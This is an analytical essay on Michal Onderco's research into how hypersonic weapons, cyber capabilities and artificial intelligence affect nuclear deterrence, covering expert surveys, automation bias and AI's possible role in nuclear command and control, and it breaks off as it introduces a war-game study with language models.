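# Michal Onderco on emerging technologies, artificial intelligence and nuclear security

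## Onderco's career and the nuclear concepts his work uses

Michal Onderco is a political scientist at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He studies how states govern nuclear weapons and, since about 2019, how newer military technologies affect the risk of nuclear war. These are chiefly hypersonic weapons (missiles and glide vehicles that fly faster than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in the atmosphere), cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), he and Madeline Zutt, then a research associate in Rotterdam, concluded from a survey of experts and interviews with decision-makers that these technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence by adding to nuclear risk. He has since written on how states negotiate rules for military AI.

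### Posts and research

Onderco studied international politics, history and international law in Bremen, Paris and Amsterdam, and received a doctorate in political science from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2014. He was a Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence in 2014–15 and a junior faculty fellow at Stanford in 2018–19. He was an associate professor in Rotterdam before becoming a full professor there on 1 July 2022. Peace Research Center Prague's page *Michal Onderčo* also lists him as a senior researcher at the center, and several of his co-authors on public opinion have ties to it.

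Erasmus University Rotterdam's profile *Michal Onderco* divides his research into three lines. The first is the global nuclear order, which includes nuclear deterrence, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the politics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Since 1970, the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons and committed its parties to pursue disarmament. The second line is the domestic side of security policy, or how voters, parties, businesses and elites shape what governments do abroad. The third is emerging technologies, "especially military artificial intelligence", and how states position themselves as rules for these technologies develop.

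All three of Onderco's monographs are about nuclear politics. *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Global South* came out in 2016. In *Networked Nonproliferation* (2021), he used archives and interviews with participants to reconstruct how diplomats agreed in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely. *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, which Cambridge University Press published in January 2026, is about nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which some European members of NATO host American nuclear weapons. It covers how European governments balanced the need for more attention to deterrence, as their strategic position worsened, against pressure from a domestic movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

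A month later he was one of the eleven authors of *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), by Bunde, Davis and colleagues, the report of a group of defence specialists that the Munich Security Conference and two universities had set up in 2024. They worked through five options for Europe if American support weakens:

- continued reliance on the United States
- a larger role for British and French forces
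- a common European deterrent
- new national arsenals
- conventional weapons alone

They endorsed none of them, and found no good way to assure deterrence with less American help.

His shorter publications are more varied. Of the ten from 2025 and 2026 on his Erasmus profile, three concern nuclear weapons or arms control, three concern the governance of emerging technology (two of these name military AI in the title), and four deal with other matters, such as European attitudes to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He now writes about AI regularly, but he approaches it through treaties, institutions and opinion. His evidence is what experts believe and how governments behave. He does not test military systems, so his work does not measure, for example, how often an AI early-warning tool raises a false alarm.

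His position on nuclear weapons influences his proposals. He is sceptical of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state in it. In an interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam, he complained that governments had hidden behind secrecy and never explained to citizens why deterrence matters. He would rather reduce the risks that nuclear weapons carry, prevent their spread and take partial steps towards disarmament than pursue an early ban.

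### What his public surveys covered

Onderco is known in large part for surveying people about nuclear weapons. *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021) drew on surveys of 2,020 Germans and 101 members of the Bundestag. Both groups doubted that American weapons on German soil had much military use, and many in both wanted them removed. In *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2022) compared citizens' and parliamentarians' views on NATO's nuclear sharing more closely.

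In *Hawks in the making?*, Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023) surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022, respondents viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably, were more willing to see nuclear weapons used, and were much less supportive of withdrawing them from Europe. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the sample cannot explain the shift. The invasion is the obvious cause, though two surveys 21 months apart cannot rule out others.

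Smetana and Onderco (2023) ran an experiment in Russia for *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*. They gave randomly chosen groups of Russian citizens different versions of a story about a war with NATO in the Baltics, in which Moscow considers a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat. Respondents were markedly more averse to the nuclear strike than to a comparable conventional one. Smetana and Onderco ran another experiment after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, found opinion stable despite Moscow's nuclear threats in the meantime.

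None of the published results from these surveys is about AI. The closest come from the Netherlands, where Onderco and the polling company Kieskompas questioned more than 1,600 people, mainly about when their country should join the ban treaty. In *Dutch public and nuclear disarmament*, Onderco reported that almost 70 per cent expected disarmament to happen once advances in emerging technologies made nuclear weapons "unnecessary". Most of the experts in his other survey did not expect this. Onderco agreed with the experts, arguing that states keep nuclear weapons partly for status and that no emerging technology comes near them in destructive power. The Dutch respondents did not expect disarmament soon, since 82 per cent also thought nuclear weapons would still exist in 50 years.

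That 70 per cent figure covers emerging technologies as a class. Someone thinking of AI and someone thinking of precision missiles would have given the same answer, so it doesn't show whether the Dutch would trust AI near a nuclear weapon. Other researchers have come closer to that question. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Onderco was not involved, and the experiment concerned autonomous weapons in general, not nuclear command.

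### How the technology project began

Onderco's work on technology started with a disagreement in a group of experts that advises the Dutch foreign ministry on nuclear arms control and disarmament. He is a member of the group, which meets about three times a year. At one meeting, around 2019, the members discussed whether hypersonic weapons would make nuclear deterrence more or less stable. They could not agree, he said in his Erasmus University Rotterdam interview, so he proposed studying the question empirically, and the ministry paid for the research.

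In the same year he became academic lead of a research programme in Rotterdam on technology, security and changing societies. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Governing Future Security* lists the programme's central questions, including how emerging technologies change how people think about security and why societies build these technologies into their policies differently. The ministry's project, "Emerging technologies and Nuclear Disarmament", was part of this programme. Partners included Stanford's security centre, the Prague centre and the University of Genoa.

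The ministry had its own reasons to want an answer, since the Netherlands relies on NATO's nuclear deterrence while its parliament and much of its public press for disarmament. A technology that unsettled deterrence would complicate both policies. Onderco and Zutt disclosed the subsidy in their articles for general readers and said the views were their own, not the ministry's. The funding seems to me less of a worry than the design.

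Experts had failed to agree when they met. A survey of more experts can measure how much they disagree and on what grounds, but it cannot show which of them is right about the weapons.

### Deterrence and stability in a crisis

To see what the advisers were arguing about, suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. Each has put some of its forces on alert, and neither wants a nuclear war. Then B's satellites detect the heat of a rocket rising from A's territory.

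So far, A has held back from a nuclear attack because B could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Preventing an attack by threatening such retaliation is called nuclear deterrence. It works only as long as A believes that enough of B's weapons would survive a first strike and that someone in B could still order their use.

The satellites are one part of B's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The rest consists of the radars that check the satellites' detections, the officers who assess them, the communication lines to B's leader, and the procedures and networks used to send an order to the missile crews. In *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?*, a 2021 article for the Dutch magazine Clingendael Spectator, Onderco and Zutt described the task as three steps: a state must detect a threat, interpret it and respond. All three steps must be completed between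 launch and impact.

Crisis stability concerns whether B's leader feels pressure to fire before the missile lands. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first. Strategic stability is a broader term, and specialists dispute its meaning. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), cited the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner, who had counted three broad uses of the phrase. The narrowest combines crisis stability with arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. This use is the most helpful here because the advisers' question about hypersonic weapons covers both whether they would tempt someone to fire early and whether they would set off an arms race.

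If the rocket carries an ordinary ballistic warhead, the warhead follows a predictable arc after the engine burns out, and B's radars can estimate where it will land. If that is an airfield far from the capital, the leader can wait. But a hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket, usually at a lower altitude, and can then change course, so B may not know until late in the flight whether the target is the airfield or the command bunker.

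Compared with a ballistic missile, a hypersonic glider mainly reduces the time in which B knows where the weapon is going. Onderco and Zutt wrote for the European Leadership Network in 2020 that hypersonic weapons can strike a target thousands of miles away within minutes and so severely shorten the time for a decision, but long-range ballistic missiles have done that for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a glider does not travel faster than a ballistic warhead, and the United States would probably detect the launch of either. A glider's flight time is shorter than that of aircraft or slower cruise missiles. At five times the speed of sound, about a mile a second, it covers 2,000 kilometres in some 21 minutes, while a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour needs more than two hours.

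Some weapons could also reduce the warning of an attack. China has reportedly tested a glider that a rocket first carried into orbit. Such a system could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the early-warning sensors that monitor the north.

B also cannot tell what warhead the glider carries. Russia's Avangard carries a nuclear one, whereas the United States is not known to be developing nuclear-armed gliders. Suppose A has fired a conventional weapon at a coastal radar to blind B's air defences, and the same radar feeds B's nuclear warning system. B sees an incoming weapon of unknown type, then loses part of its warning network, and moves its nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. A's generals see the movement by satellite and take it for preparation to launch. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows, possibly to nuclear use, through steps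 that nobody meant to have that effect. A cyberattack on the radar's communications could start the same sequence. This can happen without unusual recklessness. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out that seemingly routine military preparations can work against political efforts to prevent a war.

One response to the lack of time is to automate parts of the work. Some American analysts have even proposed a system that would direct retaliation by itself, but Onderco and Zutt would rather use AI to advise human decision-makers.

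The example so far counts against hypersonic weapons, but there is a respectable counterargument. B's leader needs to hurry only if waiting could leave B unable to retaliate. A state with missile submarines safely at sea can survive an attack and retaliate later. Gliders may even give a government less reason to fire early, by making it more confident that its retaliation would get through. Russia presents Avangard as a way to penetrate American missile defences after an attack on Russia, and some analysts see China's programme the same way. But some American analysts note that Russia could also use Avangard in a first strike against critical targets, and a rival cannot know which use Russia will choose.

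The Congressional Research Service also records the view of other sceptics, who see little change of any kind because adversaries with ballistic missiles could already reach American territory. That is a fair answer to the claim that gliders transform nuclear war between the largest powers, but it is weaker where a state has few weapons or a fragile command system. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, which introduces a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, locates the danger in non-nuclear weapons that could paralyse or limit a retaliatory strike, since a state that fears this has a motive to move first. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a Dutch report of 2025, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto similarly concluded that alarm about the new technologies is often exaggerated but the threat to retaliatory forces is real. An expert who pictures Russian gliders evading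 missile defences and one who pictures conventional gliders aimed at a small Chinese arsenal can therefore reasonably give opposite answers to the Dutch ministry's question.

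## The 2020–2021 expert survey with Madeline Zutt

In 2020 Onderco and Zutt surveyed a larger group of specialists on the question that had divided the Dutch ministry's advisers. They published the results a year later in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, under the subtitle "What does the wisdom of the crowd tell us?" Most respondents thought that hypersonic weapons, cyber capabilities and AI all destabilise nuclear deterrence. They ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive of the three and cyber second, and few expected any new technology to replace nuclear weapons. Later surveys have mostly found that these technologies add to nuclear risk, but the ranking changes with how the question describes each technology.

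### Respondents and questions

It is unclear how many experts answered. Onderco and Zutt wrote in a September 2020 commentary for the European Leadership Network that they had surveyed 400. The summary of their presentation at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that October gives the number as 427, all from outside government, while the article's abstract gives it as 85. It is not clear whether the 2020 figures count invitations or replies. 85 is the safer number to cite because the article is the final version.

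Onderco and Zutt also interviewed 14 European decision-makers. The abstract and the 2020 accounts give no percentages for any answer. The Vienna summary reports that a "vast majority" considered all three technologies destabilising, which among 85 people might mean 65 or 80.

Jaeck (2021) adapted the questionnaire for a smaller study of experts outside the West, *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, during an internship at the Prague centre. Both versions asked about inadvertent escalation, the prospects for complete disarmament, and whether new technologies can carry out strategic tasks (roughly, those states now assign to nuclear weapons). Jaeck's version described no crisis scenario. If the original had none either, each respondent had to imagine one, and experts who gave opposite answers may have been considering different scenarios.

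### How hypersonic and cyber weapons could cause escalation

Respondents worried about hypersonic weapons mainly because they expected them to leave a state much less time to respond to a warning. This expectation is too strong for a state whose satellites would detect the launch, but closer to the truth for one that relies on ground-based radar.

Ground radar detects gliders late because they fly low. *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (Futter, 2021) puts their height at roughly 30 kilometres. Because the earth curves, a ground radar can detect an object at that height only within some 600 to 700 kilometres. At five times the speed of sound, a glider covers that distance in six or seven minutes, and many gliders fly faster. A long-range ballistic warhead climbs above 1,000 kilometres, so the same radar can detect it from several thousand kilometres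 away.

Respondents also pointed to uncertainty about whether a missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional. Suppose state B, from the earlier example, has seven minutes to decide whether to fire. If it waits and the warhead is nuclear, it may lose its leader and the means of ordering retaliation, but if it fires and the warhead is conventional, it has started a nuclear war. Onderco and Zutt argued that this combination of speed and ambiguity could push states into dangerous nuclear postures, or even into striking first. A dangerous posture might mean planning to launch on warning, before anything has landed, or allowing local commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Either would raise the risk of an accident even when nobody fires a hypersonic weapon.

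Cyber weapons worried respondents because conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share equipment, like the coastal radar in the earlier example. If A hacks the radar's network to get its aircraft through, B's officers have to guess whether A wants to hide a bombing raid or a nuclear strike. A may then see B's nuclear forces go on alert without knowing that its own intrusion caused the alert.

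Hacking also creates problems that a missile strike on the radar would not. Futter describes several in discussing "left of launch" operations, which try to disable an enemy's missiles before launch. The attacker has to break in ahead of time, perhaps in peacetime, and if the victim finds the malware during a crisis, it looks like preparation for a first strike. Malware can also spread to systems the attacker never meant to touch. And while a state can roughly estimate what a rival's missile interceptors can do, it has almost no way to judge what hidden code can do, so it may fear that working weapons have been disabled.

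Onderco and Zutt's respondents thought AI contributed less to inadvertent escalation than cyber capabilities or hypersonic missiles did, according to Jaeck's comparison of the two studies. They answered in 2020, before large language models came into wide use, so their view of AI is probably the most dated part of the survey.

### Why few respondents expected a replacement for nuclear weapons

In Vienna, Onderco and Zutt explained this result by the gap in destructive power, which Onderco also stressed when he wrote about Dutch opinion. They added that some of the new tools, including cyber, are poorly suited to strategic purposes. Ten of Jaeck's eleven respondents likewise doubted that AI would replace nuclear weapons in strategic tasks. One, from Japan, argued that an AI weapon would need to be as destructive and reliable as a nuclear one, and that no nuclear power was likely to believe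 that it was.

The argument holds for retaliation against cities, where the threat depends on destructiveness, but is weaker for attacks on an enemy's missiles. Futter explains that destroying a small, hardened or mobile target used to take a large nuclear blast because missiles often landed some way off. An accurate conventional warhead might now destroy such a target. A paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2024) accordingly discusses hypersonic weapons, cyber capabilities and AI together with "strategic conventional weapons", meaning advanced non-nuclear systems built for strategic functions.

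The experts could be right that nothing will replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, even if conventional weapons take over part of their role in a first strike. That shift would be bad for disarmament, because a government that fears losing its missiles to a conventional attack has a reason to build more of them.

In the article, Onderco and Zutt themselves drew a more hopeful conclusion about disarmament, arguing that emerging technologies can also create new opportunities for it, partly by improving verification.

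### Academics and officials

In a later interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam, Onderco said the study found that academic experts and policy officials held "very different opinions" about hypersonic weapons and deterrence. He did not say which group was more worried. This disagreement may have been the most useful result for the ministry that paid for the research, because officials who take advice from academics would want to know where the two groups differ.

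The difference is hard to interpret, however, because the experts filled in a questionnaire while the decision-makers gave interviews. Some of the gap could come from the method, since people tend to qualify their views more in conversation than on a form, and officials may keep close to their government's position. Fourteen people are also too few to represent European officials, let alone those in Washington, Moscow or Beijing.

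*MAD and Taboo*, a much larger American study, compared the views of current and former US national security officials with those of 1,303 scholars of international relations and found more agreement. Majorities of both groups thought nuclear weapons useful for deterrence and doubted that an arsenal helps a country to coerce others. But officials and scholars have had decades to read each other's work on these questions. They may well differ more on a weapon that entered service in 2019, particularly if the officials have seen classified assessments of it.

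### Whether the crowd was wise

The phrase "wisdom of the crowd" refers to a real statistical effect. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) reported that pooled forecasts had repeatedly beaten single experts. If forecasters' errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out in the average.

Averaging forecasts helps much less when forecasters share their errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the average of 85 experts is as precise as that of about 3.2 independent experts, and the average of 427 is as precise as that of about 3.3. On this assumption, the uncertainty about the sample size hardly affects the precision of the survey's average, and it matters more whether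 the respondents formed their views separately.

The experts Onderco and Zutt surveyed probably did not form their views independently. Nuclear policy is a small field whose members read the same journals and attend the same conferences. Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* describes a feedback loop in which alarming literature increases the worries of risk-averse policy experts, whose assessments then add to the literature. The article describes many of the resulting fears as exaggerated. Most of the surveyed experts also came from the West, as Jaeck noted, which narrowed the range of views further.

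Organisers of forecasting tournaments can also wait for the event, score each forecaster and learn whom to trust. This survey's answers can't be checked that way, because no event will settle whether hypersonic weapons destabilise deterrence. If there is no nuclear war, both sides can claim to have been right. The survey is good evidence of what Western specialists believed in 2020, and their reasons are worth considering, but the number of specialists who gave those reasons is weak evidence that they are correct.

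### How the ranking compares with other surveys

Most of Jaeck's respondents thought AI had more impact on deterrence and disarmament than other emerging technologies, but this does not clearly reverse the original ranking. Of the 145 experts she invited in the summer of 2021, 11 took part, eight through the survey and three in interviews, and two of those were Western. With so few participants, one changed answer would move a result by nine percentage points. She had also chosen experts partly for their work on AI and nuclear issues, so they were likely to find AI important. "Impact" can also include benefits. Several respondents mentioned AI's possible uses in inspections and in monitoring arsenals, whereas the original finding concerned inadvertent escalation.

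The respondents' comments are the more valuable part of her study. Experts from China and Latin America were more worried about escalation through AI than those from Japan and the Middle East. One respondent said that some countries think heightened risk makes their deterrent more credible. A government that thinks this way might agree that AI makes escalation more likely and still not want the risk reduced.

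In a larger study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, a report for King's College London, Favaro (2021) had 61 specialists score ten narrower technologies in January and February 2021. Policy experts made up 58 per cent and scientists and technologists the rest. The specialists rated whether each technology could help to deliver a disarming first strike, weaken nuclear command, shorten decision time or spread false information in a crisis between Britain and another nuclear power. They also judged how far Britain had developed each technology, on a readiness scale from 1 to 9.

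| Technology | Impact on a crisis (1–5) | Readiness in Britain (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite weapons that strike their target | 3.84 | 2.33 |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 5.57 |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 2.68 |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 7.00 |
| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 5.67 |
| Close approaches to satellites in orbit | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Swarm robotics | 3.20 | 4.75 |
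| Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | 2.83 | 3.77 |
| AI for intelligence and surveillance | 2.75 | 5.57 |
| Small satellites for intelligence and surveillance | 2.44 | 8.20 |

Respondents rated AI-powered cyber operations almost as highly as hypersonic missiles, but put AI for surveillance second from the bottom because better information can calm a crisis. A survey that asks about "AI" as a single technology combines these uses, which may be one reason AI came last in Onderco and Zutt's survey. AI-powered cyber operations also fit two of their categories, AI and cyber.

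Hypersonic missiles scored high again, but the top scores were very close. Respondents scored only the technologies they knew, fewer than four each on average, so each score comes from about 23 people. Favaro therefore put more weight on groups of technologies with similar effects than on the ranking. She was most concerned about satellite jamming, spoofing and deepfakes, which distort information and which she judged both dangerous and easy to adopt. Onderco and Zutt's survey was unlikely to find this because it concentrated on three technologies.

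She also warned that experts can be misled by hype, and that her method scored each technology separately although they would probably do the most damage in combination. Her study is not wholly independent of the earlier one, because she cites Zutt and Onderco's commentary for the premise that a technology's effect on nuclear risk depends on how states apply it.

The most recent comparison is a survey by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which contacted about 150 of its members between January and March 2026 and received 46 valid responses from at least 15 countries. The respondents included ten ambassadors and two generals. Hypersonic delivery systems and cyber capabilities aimed at nuclear command tied for first place, with 91 per cent rating the impact of each as negative or very negative. For AI in military decision-making, the figure was 70 per cent. The order matches that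 of 2020 fairly well, although the respondents were a very different group.

If only "very negative" answers are counted, cyber leads with 52 per cent, followed by AI with 26 and hypersonic weapons with 15. Hypersonic weapons drew more negative answers than AI overall, but fewer very negative ones. The wording probably also raised the figure for cyber, because the cyber item named an attack on nuclear command, whereas the AI item covered military decisions of every kind. Members might have judged AI more harshly if the survey had asked about its use in nuclear command.

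Familiarity could also influence such rankings. *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies on Crisis Prevention and Management* (2025), a survey of Indian, Pakistani and other experts for the British think tank BASIC, found that respondents generally considered more mature technologies more disruptive. In 2020, soon after Russia had deployed its first hypersonic glider, this tendency would have favoured hypersonic weapons over AI. In Favaro's scores, however, anti-satellite weapons had the lowest readiness and the highest impact, while small satellites, the most mature technology on her list, had the lowest impact. Her readiness scores apply only to Britain, which had no hypersonic missile of its own, so the two findings may be compatible.

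### Futter's case for politics over technology

Futter, a professor of international politics at the University of Leicester, thinks much of this debate has the wrong starting point. He thinks politics matters more than technology in meeting nuclear dangers, and that several of the supposedly new dangers are older or smaller than they look. Many ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds, and engineers can give their warheads some ability to manoeuvre. Ballistic missiles can also carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Hypersonic gliders slow down as they descend, which may make them easier for some defences to hit. Computers have been part of nuclear weapon systems from the start.

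The example of France and Britain supports him. French submarines could destroy London within minutes, but Londoners do not worry about it. The same missiles would be a grave threat in the hands of a hostile state. Technology cannot explain the difference, and a survey that asks experts to rank technologies will not reveal it. APLN also asked its members about politics, and they were most concerned about a return to nuclear testing and the absence of arms control agreements. But it asked about these in a separate question, so the answers do not show whether members feared them more than cyberattacks.

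The choice of weapons still matters between hostile states, because it affects how easily their warning systems can be blinded and how long their leaders have to decide. Futter accepts this. He considers the combined effect of the new technologies considerable and recommends that nuclear powers stop targeting one another's command systems with cyber operations. Onderco and Zutt wrote that the danger comes less from the technologies themselves than from their use in the nuclear realm, at a time of crumbling agreements and belligerent leaders. The two sides are closer than their emphasis suggests, and they differ mainly over how much is new. On hypersonic weapons, Futter's view is more convincing, at least for states with early-warning satellites.

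Futter also argues that perceptions of where a technology is heading will probably matter as much as the technical facts. If leaders believe that gliders threaten their missiles, they may put those missiles on higher alert even if the belief is wrong. A survey is a sensible way to study such beliefs, since they are part of the danger. But the relevant beliefs are those of the people who would give the orders, and Onderco and Zutt mostly surveyed Western specialists outside government. By Onderco's own account, these specialists' views differed greatly from those of officials.

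## Whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control

In their 2021 article for the Clingendael Spectator, Onderco and Zutt argued that AI can advise the people who make nuclear decisions but should not replace them. They hoped that people and machines could correct each other's biases. Most later writers agree that people should make launch decisions. They are less certain that AI would make a good adviser, because people sometimes follow a machine's mistakes and language models give inconsistent advice about nuclear crises.

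### How Onderco and Zutt reach their conclusion

They begin by arguing that a government that expects hypersonic weapons to shorten its warning time may automate parts of its command system, even if it overestimates how much time it will lose. Tong Zhao, a visiting scholar at Princeton, made a similar point about language models in remarks that Common Dreams reported in 2026. He said that extremely compressed timelines may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

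Onderco and Zutt then accept much of the case against automation. They acknowledge that machines fail and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead people to give up control without meaning to. They also write that AI cannot think about context, make ethical judgements, understand intent or question an order as a person can.

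Onderco and Zutt argue that critics of AI who want only humans involved assume that humans will do anything to avoid a catastrophe. Behavioural research gives little support for this. A person's appetite for risk depends on how they perceive uncertainty, and someone who expects a bad outcome may gamble to escape it. Culture matters too, and leaders differ in how far they accept AI in their armed forces. Since neither people nor machines are reliable alone, Onderco and Zutt conclude that the useful question is where AI enters the system and how people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses.

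This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human control makes nuclear weapons safe. But a critic can consider leaders reckless and still want a human veto, because a person may catch a false alarm that a machine has missed. AI may also fail to correct human failings. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The program only gave advice, but Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased estimates strengthened their bias. Those estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

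The policymakers whom Onderco and Zutt interviewed for their wider project expected that humans would always make launch decisions. Onderco and Zutt took this as a sign that people value human judgement uncritically. They may be right, but an official could have little faith in leaders' judgement and still want someone to be accountable for a nuclear war.

### Perimetr, Poseidon and the American dead hand

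Onderco and Zutt's main example of automation is Perimetr, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated the system.

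Their other Russian example is Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear weapon. President Vladimir Putin announced its development in 2018. Poseidon is meant to carry out commands autonomously. A vehicle that steers itself after a human order raises questions about reliability and recall, but a human still decides whether to attack. Russia insists that a human is always in control of both systems.

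The American proposal went further than Perimetr. In 2019 two analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wrote that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Onderco and Zutt describe such a system as one that could detect an incoming attack, decide on a response and direct it. Perimetr required an explosion and a broken link, and then an officer, so a false radar signal alone would not have met its conditions. A system that responds before an attack lands has to act on warning data, so a false signal could start a war.

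Launch is only one of the jobs that AI could do in nuclear command:

- surveillance, such as searching satellite images for missile launchers
- early warning, or combining sensor data to judge whether an attack has begun
- decision support, such as setting out options for a leader
- launch itself

Onderco and Zutt see promise in machine learning for the first three, if it works well. They admit that this is hard to ensure, partly because an enemy could manipulate the system. They warn that a fully automated dead hand could be catastrophic. They do not rank the other uses by risk, although people have much less time to notice a mistake in early warning than in routine surveillance.

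### A false alarm with seven minutes to decide

Suppose a technician in state B, from the earlier examples, loads a training exercise into the live warning computer by mistake. The screens show missiles coming from A, with the first due to land in seven minutes. A similar false alarm occurred in the United States in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer.

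If an AI makes the decision, B probably starts a nuclear war, because the designers of the exercise made the data look exactly like an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. Someone has to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

Now suppose the AI only advises. It reports an attack within the first minute, and B's duty officer telephones the crew of a coastal radar. They see an empty sky on their own screens, so B's leader waits. The AI could also help by listing which stations have not yet confirmed the attack. Onderco and Zutt have this kind of cooperation in mind, and it works here because the officer consults a source that the technician's mistake has not affected.

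Some invented numbers illustrate how useful that call is. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of an attack on any one day is 1 in 10,000, and that the AI detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days, B can expect one attack and about ten false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. If the radar crew would see nine out of ten real attacks but sees nothing after an alarm, the probability that the alarm is real falls to about 1 per cent.

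An officer who knows that the AI raises no alarm on 99.9 per cent of peaceful days may instead conclude from an alarm that an attack is 99.9 per cent certain. That officer might not make the call, and the leader would then hear only the machine's assessment. Lin raises this problem with promises to keep a human "in the loop", because a fully automated chain from the satellites to a confident recommendation would satisfy such a promise even if the leader had no other information.

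The best-known example in favour of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 dismissed a computer's warning of an American attack as an error and did not report it to his superiors. He was right, but nobody can know how many other officers would have done the same.

### How often people follow a machine's mistakes

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured automation bias in future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university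 education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the bias, because they appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

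Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and that both groups did this much more often than they followed wrong advice. I would put little weight on this comparison. If about half of the recommendations were correct, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten of the correct ones. More likely, the count includes people who kept an answer that was already right.

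People sometimes reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Onderco and Zutt's doubts about human judgement apply well to this case.

The cadets' lower rate gives some hope that training can reduce automation bias, but the experiment cannot show that training caused it. The cadets were better at the task from the start. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

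Another result is more worrying for nuclear warning: cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. That is usually sensible, but a military would presumably install only a well-tested warning system, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines. After ten years without a mistake, B's officers might be badly prepared for the training tape. No cadet had to overrule a machine with millions of lives at stake, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often they would.

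AI's value as an adviser also depends on its accuracy. In his interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam, Onderco said that AI was increasingly doing the initial analysis of satellite data but did not perform as well as humans. The interview is undated, but he referred to Russia's "current war" in Ukraine and to an advisory meeting about three years earlier, which suggests it took place in 2022.

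The technology has since become part of large military operations. Kahn and colleagues describe the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other tools to find targets. Before 2026, an army corps with twenty people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Onderco's remark is therefore too old to describe today's systems. But these figures cover speed and staffing, and they do not compare the errors of AI and human analysts on the same images. Unlike ordinary targeting systems, nuclear early-warning systems also have no real attacks to learn from.

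### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

When Onderco and Zutt wrote, an AI adviser mostly meant a system that sorted sensor data. Language models can now discuss a crisis and recommend what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

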